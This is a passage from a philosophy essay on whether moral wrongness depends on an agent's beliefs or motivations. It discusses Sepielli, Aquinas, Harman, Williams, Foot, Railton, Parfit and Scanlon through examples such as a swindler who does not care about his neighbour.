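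Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, defends the opposite side by asking what the subjective ought is for. Someone who wants to do what he has reason to do, but isn't sure what that is, cannot simply pick the right act, any more than Susan can simply pick the drug that cures. He can only make his best try. It is no use to him to hear that he should do whatever the true moral theory requires, because that is just what he is uncertain about. (He may also be uncertain about how to deal with his uncertainty, and so on without end. Sepielli thinks that in practice the answers often converge on one act.)

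Sepielli agrees with Harman that reasoning isn't good just because someone thinks it is. He therefore recognises two kinds of subjective rightness. One depends on the probable facts and the true moral theory, as Harman's does, and the other depends on how probable the different moral theories are. He doesn't think the two can be weighed against each other, but he thinks an agent never has to choose between them. An agent who is certain of a moral theory will take both kinds to favour the same act, and one who is uncertain can be guided only by the second.

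Sepielli also thinks that the relevant probabilities are the ones we talk about when we say "there's a slight chance that this is wrong", not the agent's own degrees of confidence. Saying this is different from reporting that we are slightly confident that the act is wrong. Sepielli himself puts the chance that women have a "proper role" that excludes driving at about zero, so he doesn't have to say that Bob would be right, in any sense, to refuse, however impressed Bob was by the speaker. This is a good answer to Harman, but it means that Bob's beliefs do not settle what he ought to do, even in Sepielli's subjective sense. Bob can only go by the chances as he sees them, and he can be wrong about them. The same is true of the clannish swindler.

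### The mistaken conscience

Medieval theologians argued about a similar question, whether a mistaken conscience binds. In the twelfth century, Peter Abelard held that sin consists in contempt for God, which means consenting to something one believes God forbids. He concluded that the men who crucified Christ did not sin in this sense if they thought it was their duty, and that they would have sinned more gravely by sparing him against their conscience. The Church condemned what he said about the crucifixion. But Abelard did not think the men had acted well, because he held that an intention is good only if its object really pleases God, and their sincerity could not ensure that.

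A century later, Aquinas made two claims in *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6. The first is that it is always bad to will something against one's conscience, even if that conscience is mistaken. We choose an act as our reason presents it to us, so a man who does what he thinks is evil chooses it as evil, even if it is good. Aquinas compares him to someone who defies a proconsul's order that he mistakes for the emperor's. As far as that person knows, he is defying the emperor.

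The second claim is that following a mistaken conscience need not be good. Aquinas's example is the people who killed the Apostles believing they were serving God. An act of will is good only if its object is good in itself and also seems good to the agent, and it is bad if either condition fails. Some mistakes do excuse the agent. A man who sleeps with another man's wife because he mistakes her for his own is excused if he was not negligent. But a man who thinks it is his duty to sleep with another man's wife is not excused, because his mistake is about God's law, which he ought to know. Harman and Weatherson distinguish factual from moral mistakes in much the same way.

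Aquinas argues that a man with a mistaken conscience can avoid sin, though he seems to sin whether he obeys it or not, because his ignorance is voluntary and he can give up his mistake. This is plausible for the clannish swindler, who could listen to his cousin, but less so for the uncomprehending swindler, who may be unable to learn what he has got wrong. If he is unable, his ignorance is not voluntary, and Aquinas's own principle suggests that it might excuse him.

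### Huckleberry Finn

Aquinas's first claim has an awkward consequence for people whose consciences are worse than their feelings. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) takes an example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty about robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Then Jim calls him the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and despises himself for his weakness.

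In Bennett's reading, all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and only sympathy keeps him from doing it. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who described the murder of the Jews as a heavy duty and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions while he carried it out. Himmler had sympathies too, but he overrode them for the sake of his principles.

Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons that Bennett and another philosopher, Nomy Arpaly, draw from it. But the argument from Huck's case requires only that a boy like Bennett's Huck could exist, and surely one could. If such a boy ought to do whatever he believes is right, he ought to hand over his friend Jim. Most of us would be glad that he didn't. The most we can say against him is that he failed to do what he had decided was right, which is usually a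 fault in an agent, though here it was fortunate for Jim.

Bennett won't give his own sympathies "a blank cheque", and he thinks an Allied soldier in the Second World War was sometimes right to override his sympathies. But we can also check our principles against our sympathies and revise them. Huck never thinks of doing this. He assumes that the morality he grew up with is the only one there is, and decides to stop bothering about right and wrong. The story doesn't prove realism, since by a "bad morality" Bennett means only one whose principles he deeply disapproves of.

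### What the agent's beliefs can change

If "wrong" had a sense that depended on the agent's own moral beliefs, the indifferent swindler's act would still be wrong in that sense, because he believes it is wrong. The sense would not excuse the uncomprehending swindler either, because he has no real moral beliefs. It could excuse the clannish swindler, if he is certain enough. His beliefs do matter to how he can decide, because he has to start from the moral views he has, and anyone who wants to change his mind has to start there too. They may also affect what we think of him. A man who cheats outsiders because of misguided loyalty to his clan may be less callous than one who does it for fun.

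But the subjective ought depends on the objective one. Sepielli defines a subjectively right act as the best attempt at doing what one has objective reason to do, and an attempt can fail. Anne wants to know whether the drink will cure her husband, not whether she believes it will. A nurse who knows the drink is poison should knock it out of her hand, even though Anne is doing what she subjectively ought to do. Likewise, a bank clerk who sees what the clannish swindler is doing should stop the transfer, however clear the swindler's conscience is. If the money has already gone, the swindler still owes it to his neighbour.

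## Does an act stop being wrong for someone who has no motive to avoid it?

Suppose you try to talk a man out of swindling his neighbour. He knows that she will lose her home, and he admits that he would hate to be in her place. You bring up his mother, his reputation and the man he once hoped to be, but none of this connects with anything he wants. If you then say that he still has a reason to leave the money alone, it is hard to see what you have told him. He has made no mistake about the facts or in his reasoning, and you have already said everything about his neighbour that might matter to him.

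The best case for accepting the psychopathy objection begins with conversations like this one. Bernard Williams argued that such a man has no reason to stop, and Gilbert Harman (not Elizabeth Harman, who wrote about Anne and the poison) argued that if he has no reason to stop, it isn't wrong of him to go on. Neither was defending the man. If they are right, we can still call him cruel, lock him up and give the money back, but we have to stop saying that he ought to have acted differently.

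### How Williams decides what a person has reason to do

Williams starts *Internal and external reasons* with a crude model, which he then corrects. In this model, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would satisfy one of his desires.

One correction deals with false beliefs. A man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle he takes for gin contains petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, we can explain why, and he acted rationally given what he believed. But he only thought he had a reason to drink it. A person can also have a reason he doesn't know about, because a fact he is unaware of bears on what he wants. Williams adds that this fact has to be fairly close at hand. Otherwise we say only that he would have a reason if he knew.

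Williams says a person's reasons can start from what he calls their "subjective motivational set". This set includes desires, loyalties, projects, habits of emotional reaction and ways of evaluating things, none of which has to be selfish.

Williams also defines deliberation broadly, so that it covers much more than finding the means to an end. Someone deliberates when he works out how to fit two projects into one week, which of them matters more to him if he can't have both, or what would make for an entertaining evening. He may also imagine an outcome vividly and find that he no longer wants it, or that he now wants something new. On Williams's view, a person has a reason to act if sound deliberation of this sort could take him from his present motivations to being motivated to act. Williams leaves the limits of deliberation vague on purpose, because he sees no fixed boundary between rational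 thought and inspiration or conversion.

On this account, few people lack any motive we could appeal to. A swindler who remembers his grandmother worrying about money may be able to get from that memory to pity for his neighbour, even if he never has. Williams makes a similar point about a man who needs medicine but says he doesn't care about his health. When we tell him he has a reason to take it, we may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well. We have to say he has no reason only if we are sure he doesn't want this, and Williams remarks that we seldom are.

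Williams's hardest case is a husband who is cruel to his wife and has nothing in him that anyone could appeal to. On Williams's account, this husband has no reason to treat her better. Williams thinks we can still sensibly tell people like him that they are inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, or that life would be a lot nicer if they were different. Someone who adds that the husband has a reason to change seems to be accusing him of irrationality as well, and Williams calls this accusation "bluff".

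Williams argues for this with a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. The family mean that he has an "external" reason, one that holds whatever his motivations are. Williams's argument against such reasons runs roughly as follows.

1. If something is a reason to act, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
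2. An external reason can't by itself explain why Owen enlists, since it is supposed to exist even while he has no motive to enlist.
3. Owen's coming to believe in the reason could explain it. But once he believes that family honour is a reason to enlist, he has a motive, so he now has an internal reason.
4. The family must therefore mean that Owen would come to believe it if he considered the matter correctly, and not just because a moving speech carried him away. In other words, correct deliberation would motivate him to enlist whatever his motivations had been to begin with.
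5. But this deliberation has nothing to start from. If something in Owen could have led him there, he would have had an internal reason all along.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Williams assumes that considering a matter correctly means reasoning from motivations one already has. His opponents can answer that a person might come to recognise that a consideration counts without reasoning from anything he already wanted. Williams finds this obscure, but he hasn't shown it is impossible.

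Williams also saw that blame is a difficulty for his view. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), he notes that we seem able to blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motivation to be concerned about her. If blaming someone implies that he had a reason to act differently, the husband seems to have an external reason.

Even if Williams is right about reasons, the husband could still be acting wrongly. Williams calls the relation between "there is a reason for him to" and "he ought to" obscure, and does not treat them as equivalent. Someone could accept his whole account and hold, like Philippa Foot, that the husband acts wrongly but has no reason to stop. The psychopathy objection also depends on moral rationalism, which links wrongness to reasons. Harman defends a claim of that kind.

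### Harman's inner judgements

Harman's "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015) discusses a class of moral judgements that he calls inner judgements. These say that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. Harman claims that we make them only about people who we think could be motivated by the relevant moral considerations.

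Suppose intelligent beings land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an act would injure us gives them no reason to avoid it. We would resist them, and might have to destroy them, but Harman finds it odd to say that they ought not to attack us or that it would be wrong of them to do so.

His next example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated. This man has learned since childhood to honour the "family" and despise everyone else, and his current assignment is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. Any argument that he shouldn't would merely amuse him. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him. But Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, since this implies that our moral considerations carry some weight with him.

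Harman also thinks that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds odd because it is too weak. He denies that the size of the crime explains this, and compares Hitler with Stalin, who also had millions killed. An admirer might picture Stalin as dreading the killings but going ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative was an even greater disaster. Harman thinks we can comfortably say that it was wrong of this Stalin to do what he did. He concludes that Hitler is different because he was "beyond the motivational reach of the relevant moral considerations" (quoted in Lomasky, *Harman's Moral Relativism*).

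Harman thinks we can still condemn such people and what they do. We can call someone evil, a traitor or an enemy without making an inner judgement, and in Harman's view calling Hitler evil even implies that our reasons against the killings were not reasons for him. We can say that it ought not to be the case that people go around murdering bank managers, which evaluates a state of affairs. We can also say that what Hitler did was wrong, which evaluates the act, whereas "it was wrong of him" describes a relation between the act and the agent.

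So on Harman's view, the neighbour in our example can say that the swindle was wrong even if the man who swindled her had no motive to refrain, but she can't say that it was wrong of him. Harman can therefore agree with a realist that what the man did was wrong. They disagree about whether he ought to have left the money alone.

Harman explains inner judgements as having a hidden relativity, like judgements of size. A dog can be large for a chihuahua but small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. He writes the moral "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought (A, D, C, M). It means roughly that D is the course the best reasons support for agent A, given A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C.

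It is uncontroversial that "ought" judgements are relative to considerations. Given that you promised, you ought to go to the meeting, but given that you are the only surviving relative, you ought to go to the funeral. Harman is a relativist because he also makes these judgements relative to attitudes. Normally the speaker assumes that he, his listeners and the agent all share these attitudes. When he doesn't share them, he usually says so, as in "as a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek, but I propose to hit back". If the agent has no suitable attitudes, the judgement has nothing to be relative to.

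All this depends on the assumption that reasons come from a person's goals, desires and intentions. Harman says he is making this assumption and setting aside Kant's view that reason itself can motivate.

Harman also suggests that the shared attitudes are intentions to keep to an implicit agreement. Most people think that a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others, because the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. Harman explains this difference as the result of bargaining. Everyone gains if nobody harms anybody, but the rich and strong would lose from a strong duty to help, so the parties settle for a weak one. Lomasky repeats Christopher New's objection that a strong, poor man gains little from an agreement not to harm a weak, rich man he could otherwise rob, so it is unclear why he would agree to it.

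Even if morality began as a bargain, it might still bind people who never agreed to it, as laws do. Harman needs to show that moral demands differ from laws in this respect, and he tried to do so three years later.

### The argument from two premises

In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman relies less on how sentences sound. He argues from two premises that two people can be subject to different moral demands even when no deeper moral demand that binds them both explains the difference.

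Harman's first premise is that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or would accept it but for some non-moral failing, such as ignorance of the facts, not thinking something through, irrationality, stupidity, confusion or mental illness. The second premise is that some people who are subject to moral demands reject a demand that applies to others, without any such failing. Harman's examples are professional criminals who would kill for gain without qualms. He admits that some philosophers think such people must be irrational, and that psychological theories support both sides.

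He defends the first premise by comparing morality with the law. A law can require something of a person even when there is no penalty for disobeying and he has no other reason to obey. Harman thinks morality can't be like this. If a moral demand applies to someone, he has a compelling reason to comply, which means he could decide to comply by reasoning well. This view combines moral rationalism with reasons internalism. Harman kept the connection between moral demands and reasons in later versions. A seminar note, *Harman Relativism Truth and Testing*, defines the moral framework that applies to a person as a set of demands that he has strong reasons to follow.

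Critics have long suspected that the argument shifts between two meanings of "reason". William Frankena argued in 1958 that the word can mean a reason to think that someone ought to act, or a motive for acting. A duty plausibly always comes with a reason in the first sense, and a motive can plausibly always move the person who has it. But an argument that switches between the two senses doesn't show that a duty always comes with a motive. Harman replied that Frankena had given no evidence for the ambiguity.

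Tilley (2004) gives a better reply in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, which is that "a reason for someone to do something" means neither of these things. Pryce has asked his friends to remind him that he ought to return Rae's ring. Because his judgements about what he ought to do are nearly always correct, his request is a reason to think that he ought to return it, but it isn't a reason for him to return it. Peg wants to take an English course and has forgotten that E101 is the only one on offer, so there is a reason for her to enrol in E101, although she has no motive to. If "reason" has this meaning throughout, the argument is valid and its premises are at least plausible. This seems right, so critics have to show that one of the premises is false.

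Surprisingly, the first premise implies that a moral demand can apply to a psychopath but not to a sane, clever and well-informed contract killer. Harman's list of failings includes mental illness, so the demand not to swindle people applies to a psychopath who rejects it only because he is mentally ill.

Harman would have to explain why the demand still applies to someone who lacks concern for others because of illness, but not to someone who lacks it because of a criminal upbringing. Correcting a false belief lets a man see what his existing motivations support, but curing a psychopath, if anyone could, might give him a concern for others that he had never had. Williams would not count gaining that concern as deliberating from the motivations the psychopath started with.

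The psychopath is also a poor example of someone with a different morality. Tilley (1995), in *Two Kinds of Moral Relativism*, considers sociopaths whose motivations are so unlike ours that they share none of our moral requirements, and they may have no others. There could then be a single true morality that does not apply to everyone, a much weaker conclusion than most relativists want. Harman himself notes that a non-relativist can say infants are subject to no moral demands. The clannish swindler suits Harman's argument better than the psychopath because he has a code of his own.

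### Is "it was wrong of him" odd, or only pointless to say to him?

Lomasky agrees that there is something dubious about telling the killer that he ought not to kill Ortcutt. He thinks the remark is merely useless, since nothing we say will change the killer's mind, and we don't usually give people advice we know they will ignore.

To show the difference, Lomasky describes remarks that really do make no sense. If his friend Jones runs over a pedestrian, Lomasky can sensibly tell Jones that he ought not to have done it, even if Lomasky is mistaken, but he can't sensibly say this to Jones's station wagon. Or suppose a man in a park frightens a small boy by stroking his hair, but brain damage prevents the man from understanding any reproach. Lomasky thinks it would then make no sense to say, even to somebody else, that the man ought not to have done it.

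The killer is different, because he understands us but rejects what we say. Lomasky imagines telling him that everyone has a job to do, that his is to kill Ortcutt, and that he ought to get it over with. The killer would agree. Lomasky argues that if "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense, then so should "you ought not to kill Ortcutt". This test isn't decisive, because Harman can say that the encouragement appeals to the killer's loyalty to the family, while the criticism appeals to a concern for Ortcutt that he lacks. Lomasky objects that this reply uses the theory to explain away the evidence against it.

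His other test is more convincing. Suppose you are talking to a devout follower of Kant who hates murder but thinks that people should keep their promises, and who knows that the killer has promised to do the job. He trusts your moral judgement and asks what you think. "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" is a good answer. It isn't pointless, since it may settle your friend's mind, and it doesn't sound like a misuse of language. According to Harman it should sound like one, because the killer is equally unreachable whether we talk about him or to him.

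Harman allows that people sometimes make inner judgements insincerely. A parent may speak as if a child already cared about fairness, hoping the child will begin to, and a politician may do the same with voters. But in Lomasky's conversation nobody is pretending that the killer cares about Ortcutt.

The Hitler example can also count against Harman. If "it was wrong of Hitler" is too weak, it is an understatement, and understatements are usually true. It also sounds natural to say "it was wrong of him, and in fact it was evil". On Harman's account this should sound like a contradiction, since "wrong of him" implies that Hitler had our reasons to refrain and "evil" implies that he didn't.

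The contrast with Stalin also has a simpler explanation. Harman's imaginary Stalin was trying to prevent a disaster, so listeners might wonder whether he was justified, and "it was wrong of him" answers that question, which nobody has about Hitler.

By 1978 Harman had partly conceded this. Frankena had objected that anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to calling any relevantly similar act wrong, whoever does it. Harman granted that many people may use moral words in this way. He proposed that relativists change their own usage, as Einstein changed the way physicists used "simultaneous" and "mass". But if ordinary speakers do apply "wrong" to everyone alike, then "it would be wrong of him to kill Ortcutt" is ordinary English, and Harman is recommending a reform. He has to argue for that reform from his two premises, because he can't support it by appealing to how the sentence sounds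 to people who haven't accepted the reform.

### Wrongness, advice and blame

Even if Harman's examples don't show that inner judgements are false of the killer, they may still show that advice has to appeal to something the other person cares about. As advice, "You ought to apologise to her" is useless to a man who doesn't care whether she forgives him. But the same sentence can also state what he owes her, and his not caring doesn't make that false.

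Kalef, in *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism*, suggests that Harman's argument is really about blame. Taken at face value, it implies that if Stalin could feel remorse and Hitler couldn't, then Stalin acted wrongly and Hitler did not. Kalef thinks it seems to show only that nobody can rightly be blamed for doing what he had no psychological reason to avoid. This would be an objective moral fact about blame, which a realist could accept.

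Kalef is right that a claim about blame is easier to defend than a claim about wrongness, but the claim about blame doesn't fit Harman's examples very well. Harman says that "wrong of him" is too mild for Hitler and that we want to call him evil. He doesn't say that Hitler deserves less condemnation than Stalin. The feeling that "wrong" isn't strong enough doesn't support the view that Hitler was blameless because he couldn't have cared.

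Kalef gives another example similar to the swindler. In an imaginary world, people sometimes get the chance to defraud an old-age pensioner of all her savings without any risk. Some of them could be brought to care about her and others couldn't. The utilitarians and Pentecostals in this world condemn the fraud in both cases. Kalef uses the example to show that an appraiser relativist need not be an agent relativist. It also shows how unusual Harman's exemption is, because utilitarians and religious believers disagree about a great deal, yet neither group considers whether the fraudster could be made to care.

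### Do the worst agents get off?

Suppose two men carry out the swindle together. One feels a little sorry for the neighbour but does it anyway, and the other feels nothing. According to Harman, it was wrong of the first man but not of the second. The second man therefore seems to avoid a charge of wrongdoing by being the worse person.

Harman would deny that the person with no motive has gained anything. People who don't accept the agreement are outside it, and in extreme cases they are outlaws or enemies. We can fight them without first persuading them that they ought to surrender, though Harman adds that the agreement may itself limit what we do to them. An ordinary person can't use relativism to excuse himself either, because Harman accepts that if something is wrong for someone else, it would also be wrong for me in a similar situation. He rejects only the reverse, that whatever is wrong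 for me is wrong for everybody.

This answers the complaint that Harman is too lenient towards psychopaths, but it doesn't help the neighbour much. She thinks that the man owes her the money and ought to give it back. If moral reasons can't move him, Harman lets her say that he is wicked, that what he did was wrong, and that it would be good if the police recovered the money, but not that he ought to return it. Yet it is right to take the money from him by force partly because he owes it to her, and it is strange that he should stop owing it because he doesn't care.

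Harman faces the same difficulty on a larger scale with slavery. He imagines a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, and nothing in their shared moral understanding counts against it. We can say that the society is unjust and that slavery ought not to exist there, but Harman thinks it would be inappropriate to say that it was morally wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He doubts that such a society could exist, because people try to make their attitudes coherent, and it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free. But he also says that the tendency toward coherence is limited, which is why most people's concern for animals remains weak. If it were too weak to move the slave owners, Harman would have to deny that any owner ought to have freed his slaves, however clearly he understood what slavery did to them.

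## Can an act be wrong for someone whatever that person cares about?

Harman's slave owner understands what slavery does to people, and nothing could make him care. Anyone who still thinks he ought to free his slaves has to give up either moral rationalism, which ties wrongness to reasons, or reasons internalism, which ties reasons to motivation. These are the psychopathy objection's two general premises.

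Philippa Foot, Peter Railton and David Brink reject moral rationalism, while Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon reject reasons internalism. J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce accept both premises and conclude that nothing is wrong for anyone. We can compare these views by considering the swindler at his worst, when he is certain that nobody will catch him, knows that his neighbour will lose her home, and doesn't care.

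### Wrong, but no reason to stop

Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) starts from how we use the word "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he isn't going where we thought, we take the advice back. But we don't take back "you shouldn't swindle her" when we learn that the swindler doesn't care about her welfare. Kant called advice like that given to the traveller a hypothetical imperative, because it depends on what the person wants. He thought that moral judgements were categorical imperatives, which bind people whatever they want.

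Foot replies that etiquette works the same way. The rule that an invitation in the third person should be answered in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take this back when he hears that the man is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Yet hardly anyone believes that such rules give everyone a reason to obey them. If we don't withdraw a "should", this shows only that some standard applies to the person, who may still have no reason to meet it.

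So the swindler acts wrongly, because he breaks a moral standard that applies to everyone. But Foot thinks that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". On her view, the swindler isn't irrational, because he isn't defeating his own purposes.

Many people feel that morality is inescapable in a way that etiquette is not, and Foot asks what this could mean. She compares the claim that we "have to" be honest with other uses of "have to". A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it, and a nurse has to make her rounds as long as she accepts the job. We don't "have to" be honest in any of these senses. Foot suspects that we are noticing only a feeling left by strict moral teaching. She compares it to the feeling of falling, which people can have when they aren't moving.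 Nobody looks for a special sense of "falling" to make that feeling true.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot always held that facts about human life determine what morality requires, though her comparison with etiquette is often misread as implying that morality is just local custom. That reading would let the clannish swindler appeal to the customs of his clan. In an earlier paper, she imagined someone who thinks it is a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. To make this a moral judgement, he has to connect it with some human good or harm, not just praise people who do it.

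On Railton's (1986) account in *Moral Realism*, an act is right to the extent that it comes close to what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and we had full and vivid information about them. A person's interests are what is good for him, which may differ from what he currently wants. The swindler's interests count too, but whatever he buys with the money will hardly matter as much to him as her home does to her. Whether he cares about her doesn't affect this comparison.

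Railton uses the example of a roof that collapsed under snow to show how an "ought" can state a fact. When someone explains that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight, not two by six, they are stating what a roof of that design needs to hold up that much snow. If the builder had been hoping for a collapse so that he could claim the insurance, he would have had no reason to use thicker rafters, but the roof would still have needed them.

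Railton therefore denies that every rational agent has some reason to obey moral demands, but he thinks the demands can apply even to an agent who has no such reason. Talk of categorical imperatives tends to merge these two issues. His example is Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks his word and steals whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" He understands what justice is, since in planning his frauds he has to tell people who really are just from those who only look it. The knave thinks moralists have spread a myth that anyone who sees what is just will automatically have a reason to do it. This doesn't make him doubt that justice exists, just as the myth that the rich are never truly happy doesn't make him doubt that wealth exists.

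Brink reached a similar position in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He thinks that whether we have reason to do what is right depends on what morality requires, what people are like and which theory of reasons is correct. On his view, we can't settle the question just by analysing the word "wrong", so we can't dismiss the amoralist as a contradiction in terms.

### Does this leave morality with any authority?

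Critics say that if Foot is right, morality has no authority. Colin McGinn complained in *Good Things*, in the London Review of Books, that on her view the badness of murder gives him no more reason to refrain from it than English table manners give him to keep his fork out of his right hand. Parfit's claim in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* that "morality matters because we have reasons not to act wrongly" makes the complaint more general. If some people have no such reasons, it is unclear why it should matter to them that what they do is wrong.

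Foot answers in part that McGinn's comparison fits only someone who cares as little about murder victims as about forks. Kant thought that people who don't act from duty are pursuing their own pleasure or happiness, and Foot thinks this is bad psychology. A charitable person wants other people to be well, and wants it for their sake. In an earlier version of Foot's paper, a man asks why he should not steal when he could get away with it. Someone points out how much worse off people are when they must constantly guard their possessions. This is a reason not to steal for anyone who cares how people in the community fare, as most of us do.

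Foot also denies that morality would collapse if people believed her. Her example is the siege of Leningrad, when only the contingent fact that other citizens were also devoted to the city stood between the inhabitants and the Germans, and this did not trouble them. She suggests that we think of ourselves as volunteers fighting together for liberty and justice. She agrees that, morally, the man who doesn't care ought to. But she thinks that those who expect this "ought" to give him a reason are treating it as if it had "a magic force".

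Railton also compares morality with science. He thinks that what it is rational for someone to believe depends partly on their aims, so accepting a well-supported scientific theory might only hinder a person's aims. Nobody concludes from this that the theory is false, or false for that person. If scientific facts can exist without giving everyone a reason to accept them, moral facts can exist without giving everyone a reason to obey them.

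These replies show that an act can really be wrong, and its wrongness matter a great deal to most people, without everyone having a reason not to do it. They help the neighbour less, because the man who robbed her was never one of the volunteers, and she isn't worried that the volunteers will desert. On Foot's view, she can say that he wronged her and that other people have good reason to stop him, but not that he ignored a reason he had not to take the money.

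### Foot changes her mind

Foot became dissatisfied with this view. Brown's obituary, *Philippa Foot*, notes that she published a recantation in 1994. The online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot* quotes a later passage in which she explains that she had still held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and had taken it for granted that reasons must rest on desires. She conceded that her critics had rightly accused her of reintroducing subjectivity at the level of rationality.

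Even in 1972 she had made one exception. She thought everyone has a reason to look after his own interests, whether he wants to or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that readers often miss this. But if a man who doesn't care about his own old age still has a reason to provide for it, then not caring doesn't always remove a reason, and she needs to explain why not caring about his neighbour's old age removes his reason to provide for that.

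In her later work, Foot no longer needed the exception. Oxford University Press summarises her example of someone who gives up smoking. Foot says that he recognises and acts on a reason all of us have, to be concerned for our future, whereas we might say that he must want a healthy old age.

Foot was also influenced by Warren Quinn's argument that if being rational just means getting what you want efficiently, then rationality requires a cruel man to be efficiently cruel, and it would be odd to admire such a capacity as a master virtue. Her own example was a farm boy from the Sudetenland who was about to die for refusing to join the SS. He wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience. Foot thought his choice was rational, and that she could say so without first showing that it served his interests or his strongest desire. If a theory of rationality made the choice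 look doubtful, she counted that as evidence against the theory.

By then she thought that we should judge how well people reason by what human beings need to live well, much as we judge a plant's roots by what that kind of plant needs. On this view, someone who gives no weight to justice reasons badly. But she didn't think moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, and she allowed that a captured soldier may lie to save himself.

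This gives the swindler a reason to leave the money alone, but Knave might agree that he is a defective human being and again ask why he should mind. Foot would answer that he is looking for a standard of rationality independent of goodness, and that there isn't one. The theory also depends on what human beings are like, so it would not obviously give a reason to Harman's extraterrestrials, who care nothing for human life.

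### Parfit's argument from future agony

Parfit rejected reasons internalism without relying on human nature. According to Parfit (2001), facts give us reasons. Someone's fingerprints on a gun can be a reason to believe something, and the fact that an ambulance might save a life is a reason to call one. We can say that a reason counts in favour of a belief, a desire or an act, but this only restates the idea. Parfit thinks that we can't define it in simpler terms, any more than we can define necessity. He contrasts theories on which all practical reasons come from our desires or aims with theories, like his own, on which they come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing.

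Parfit's best-known argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), is about agony. Suppose a man will be in agony next week unless he takes a pill today. He knows this, has imagined the pain vividly and has made no mistake in his reasoning, but he has no desire now to avoid the agony. The argument can run as follows.

1. Everyone has a reason to try to avoid his own future agony.
2. If reasons internalism is true, the man has a reason to take the pill only if sound deliberation from his present motivations could move him to take it.
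3. Sound deliberation could not move him, because nothing he wants now would lead him there.
4. So if reasons internalism is true, he has no reason to take the pill, and reasons internalism must be false.

According to reasons internalism, his reasons today depend on the motivations he has today. Next week he will desperately want the pain to stop, but that desire is not among his present motivations. Internalists could also count future desires, but then they would be admitting that he has a reason that none of his present motivations supports.

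They can also deny that he has any reason to take the pill. In an earlier book, Parfit imagined someone who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of agony on a future Tuesday. Sharon Street argues that if we describe such a person in full, with a coherent outlook of his own, he becomes so alien that it no longer seems obvious that he has a reason he fails to recognise. Our intuitions about very strange people are unreliable, but it is still hard to believe that a man facing a week of agony has no reason to swallow a pill. That judgement seems more secure than any general theory of reasons.

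But the argument is about a man's own agony, and the swindler will not suffer. Someone could accept that everyone has a reason to protect his own future but deny that everyone has a reason to protect other people's, as Foot did in 1972. The psychopathy objection would then need only a small change to its second premise, which would now say that a person has a reason to act only if the act serves his own interests or something he could be moved to care about. Leaving his neighbour's money alone serves neither for the swindler. Parfit would say that agony is worth preventing because of what it is like, which doesn't depend on whose it is. That seems plausible, but it goes beyond the case of the pill.

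### What the cruel husband fails to see

Scanlon argues directly about other people in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), using Williams's example of the cruel husband. Williams was willing to call this man inconsiderate and cruel, but denied that the man has a reason to treat his wife better.

Scanlon thinks that anyone who uses these words has already conceded the point. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that he gives his wife's distress less weight than it deserves. If her distress were no reason for him to act differently, it is hard to see how he would be failing.

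Williams can resist the last step. He can say that the husband is defective by our standards, which reflect what we care about, but that it doesn't follow that the husband has a reason by his own. Scanlon then asks us to think about our own reasons. Suppose a better husband stops shouting because he sees that his wife is upset. If asked why, he will say that she was upset, not that he happens to want her not to be. He takes her distress to be the reason, and if he is right, it would also be a reason for a husband in his position who didn't care. Some reasons do depend on what we like, such as Ronnie's reason to go to the party, where there will be dancing, but a husband's reason to be kind to his wife doesn't seem to.

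Scanlon calls people irrational only when they fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be a reason. The husband doesn't judge his wife's distress to be a reason, so Scanlon can say that he has a reason without accusing him of irrationality. In Scanlon's view, the husband is wrong about what counts as a reason, as someone with no ear for music might be wrong about which of two pieces is better. This answers Williams's charge of "bluff", which assumed that the husband was being accused of irrationality. But Williams can still ask how anyone could discover what counts as a reason, if not by reasoning from what he already cares about.

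### Are such reasons too strange to exist?

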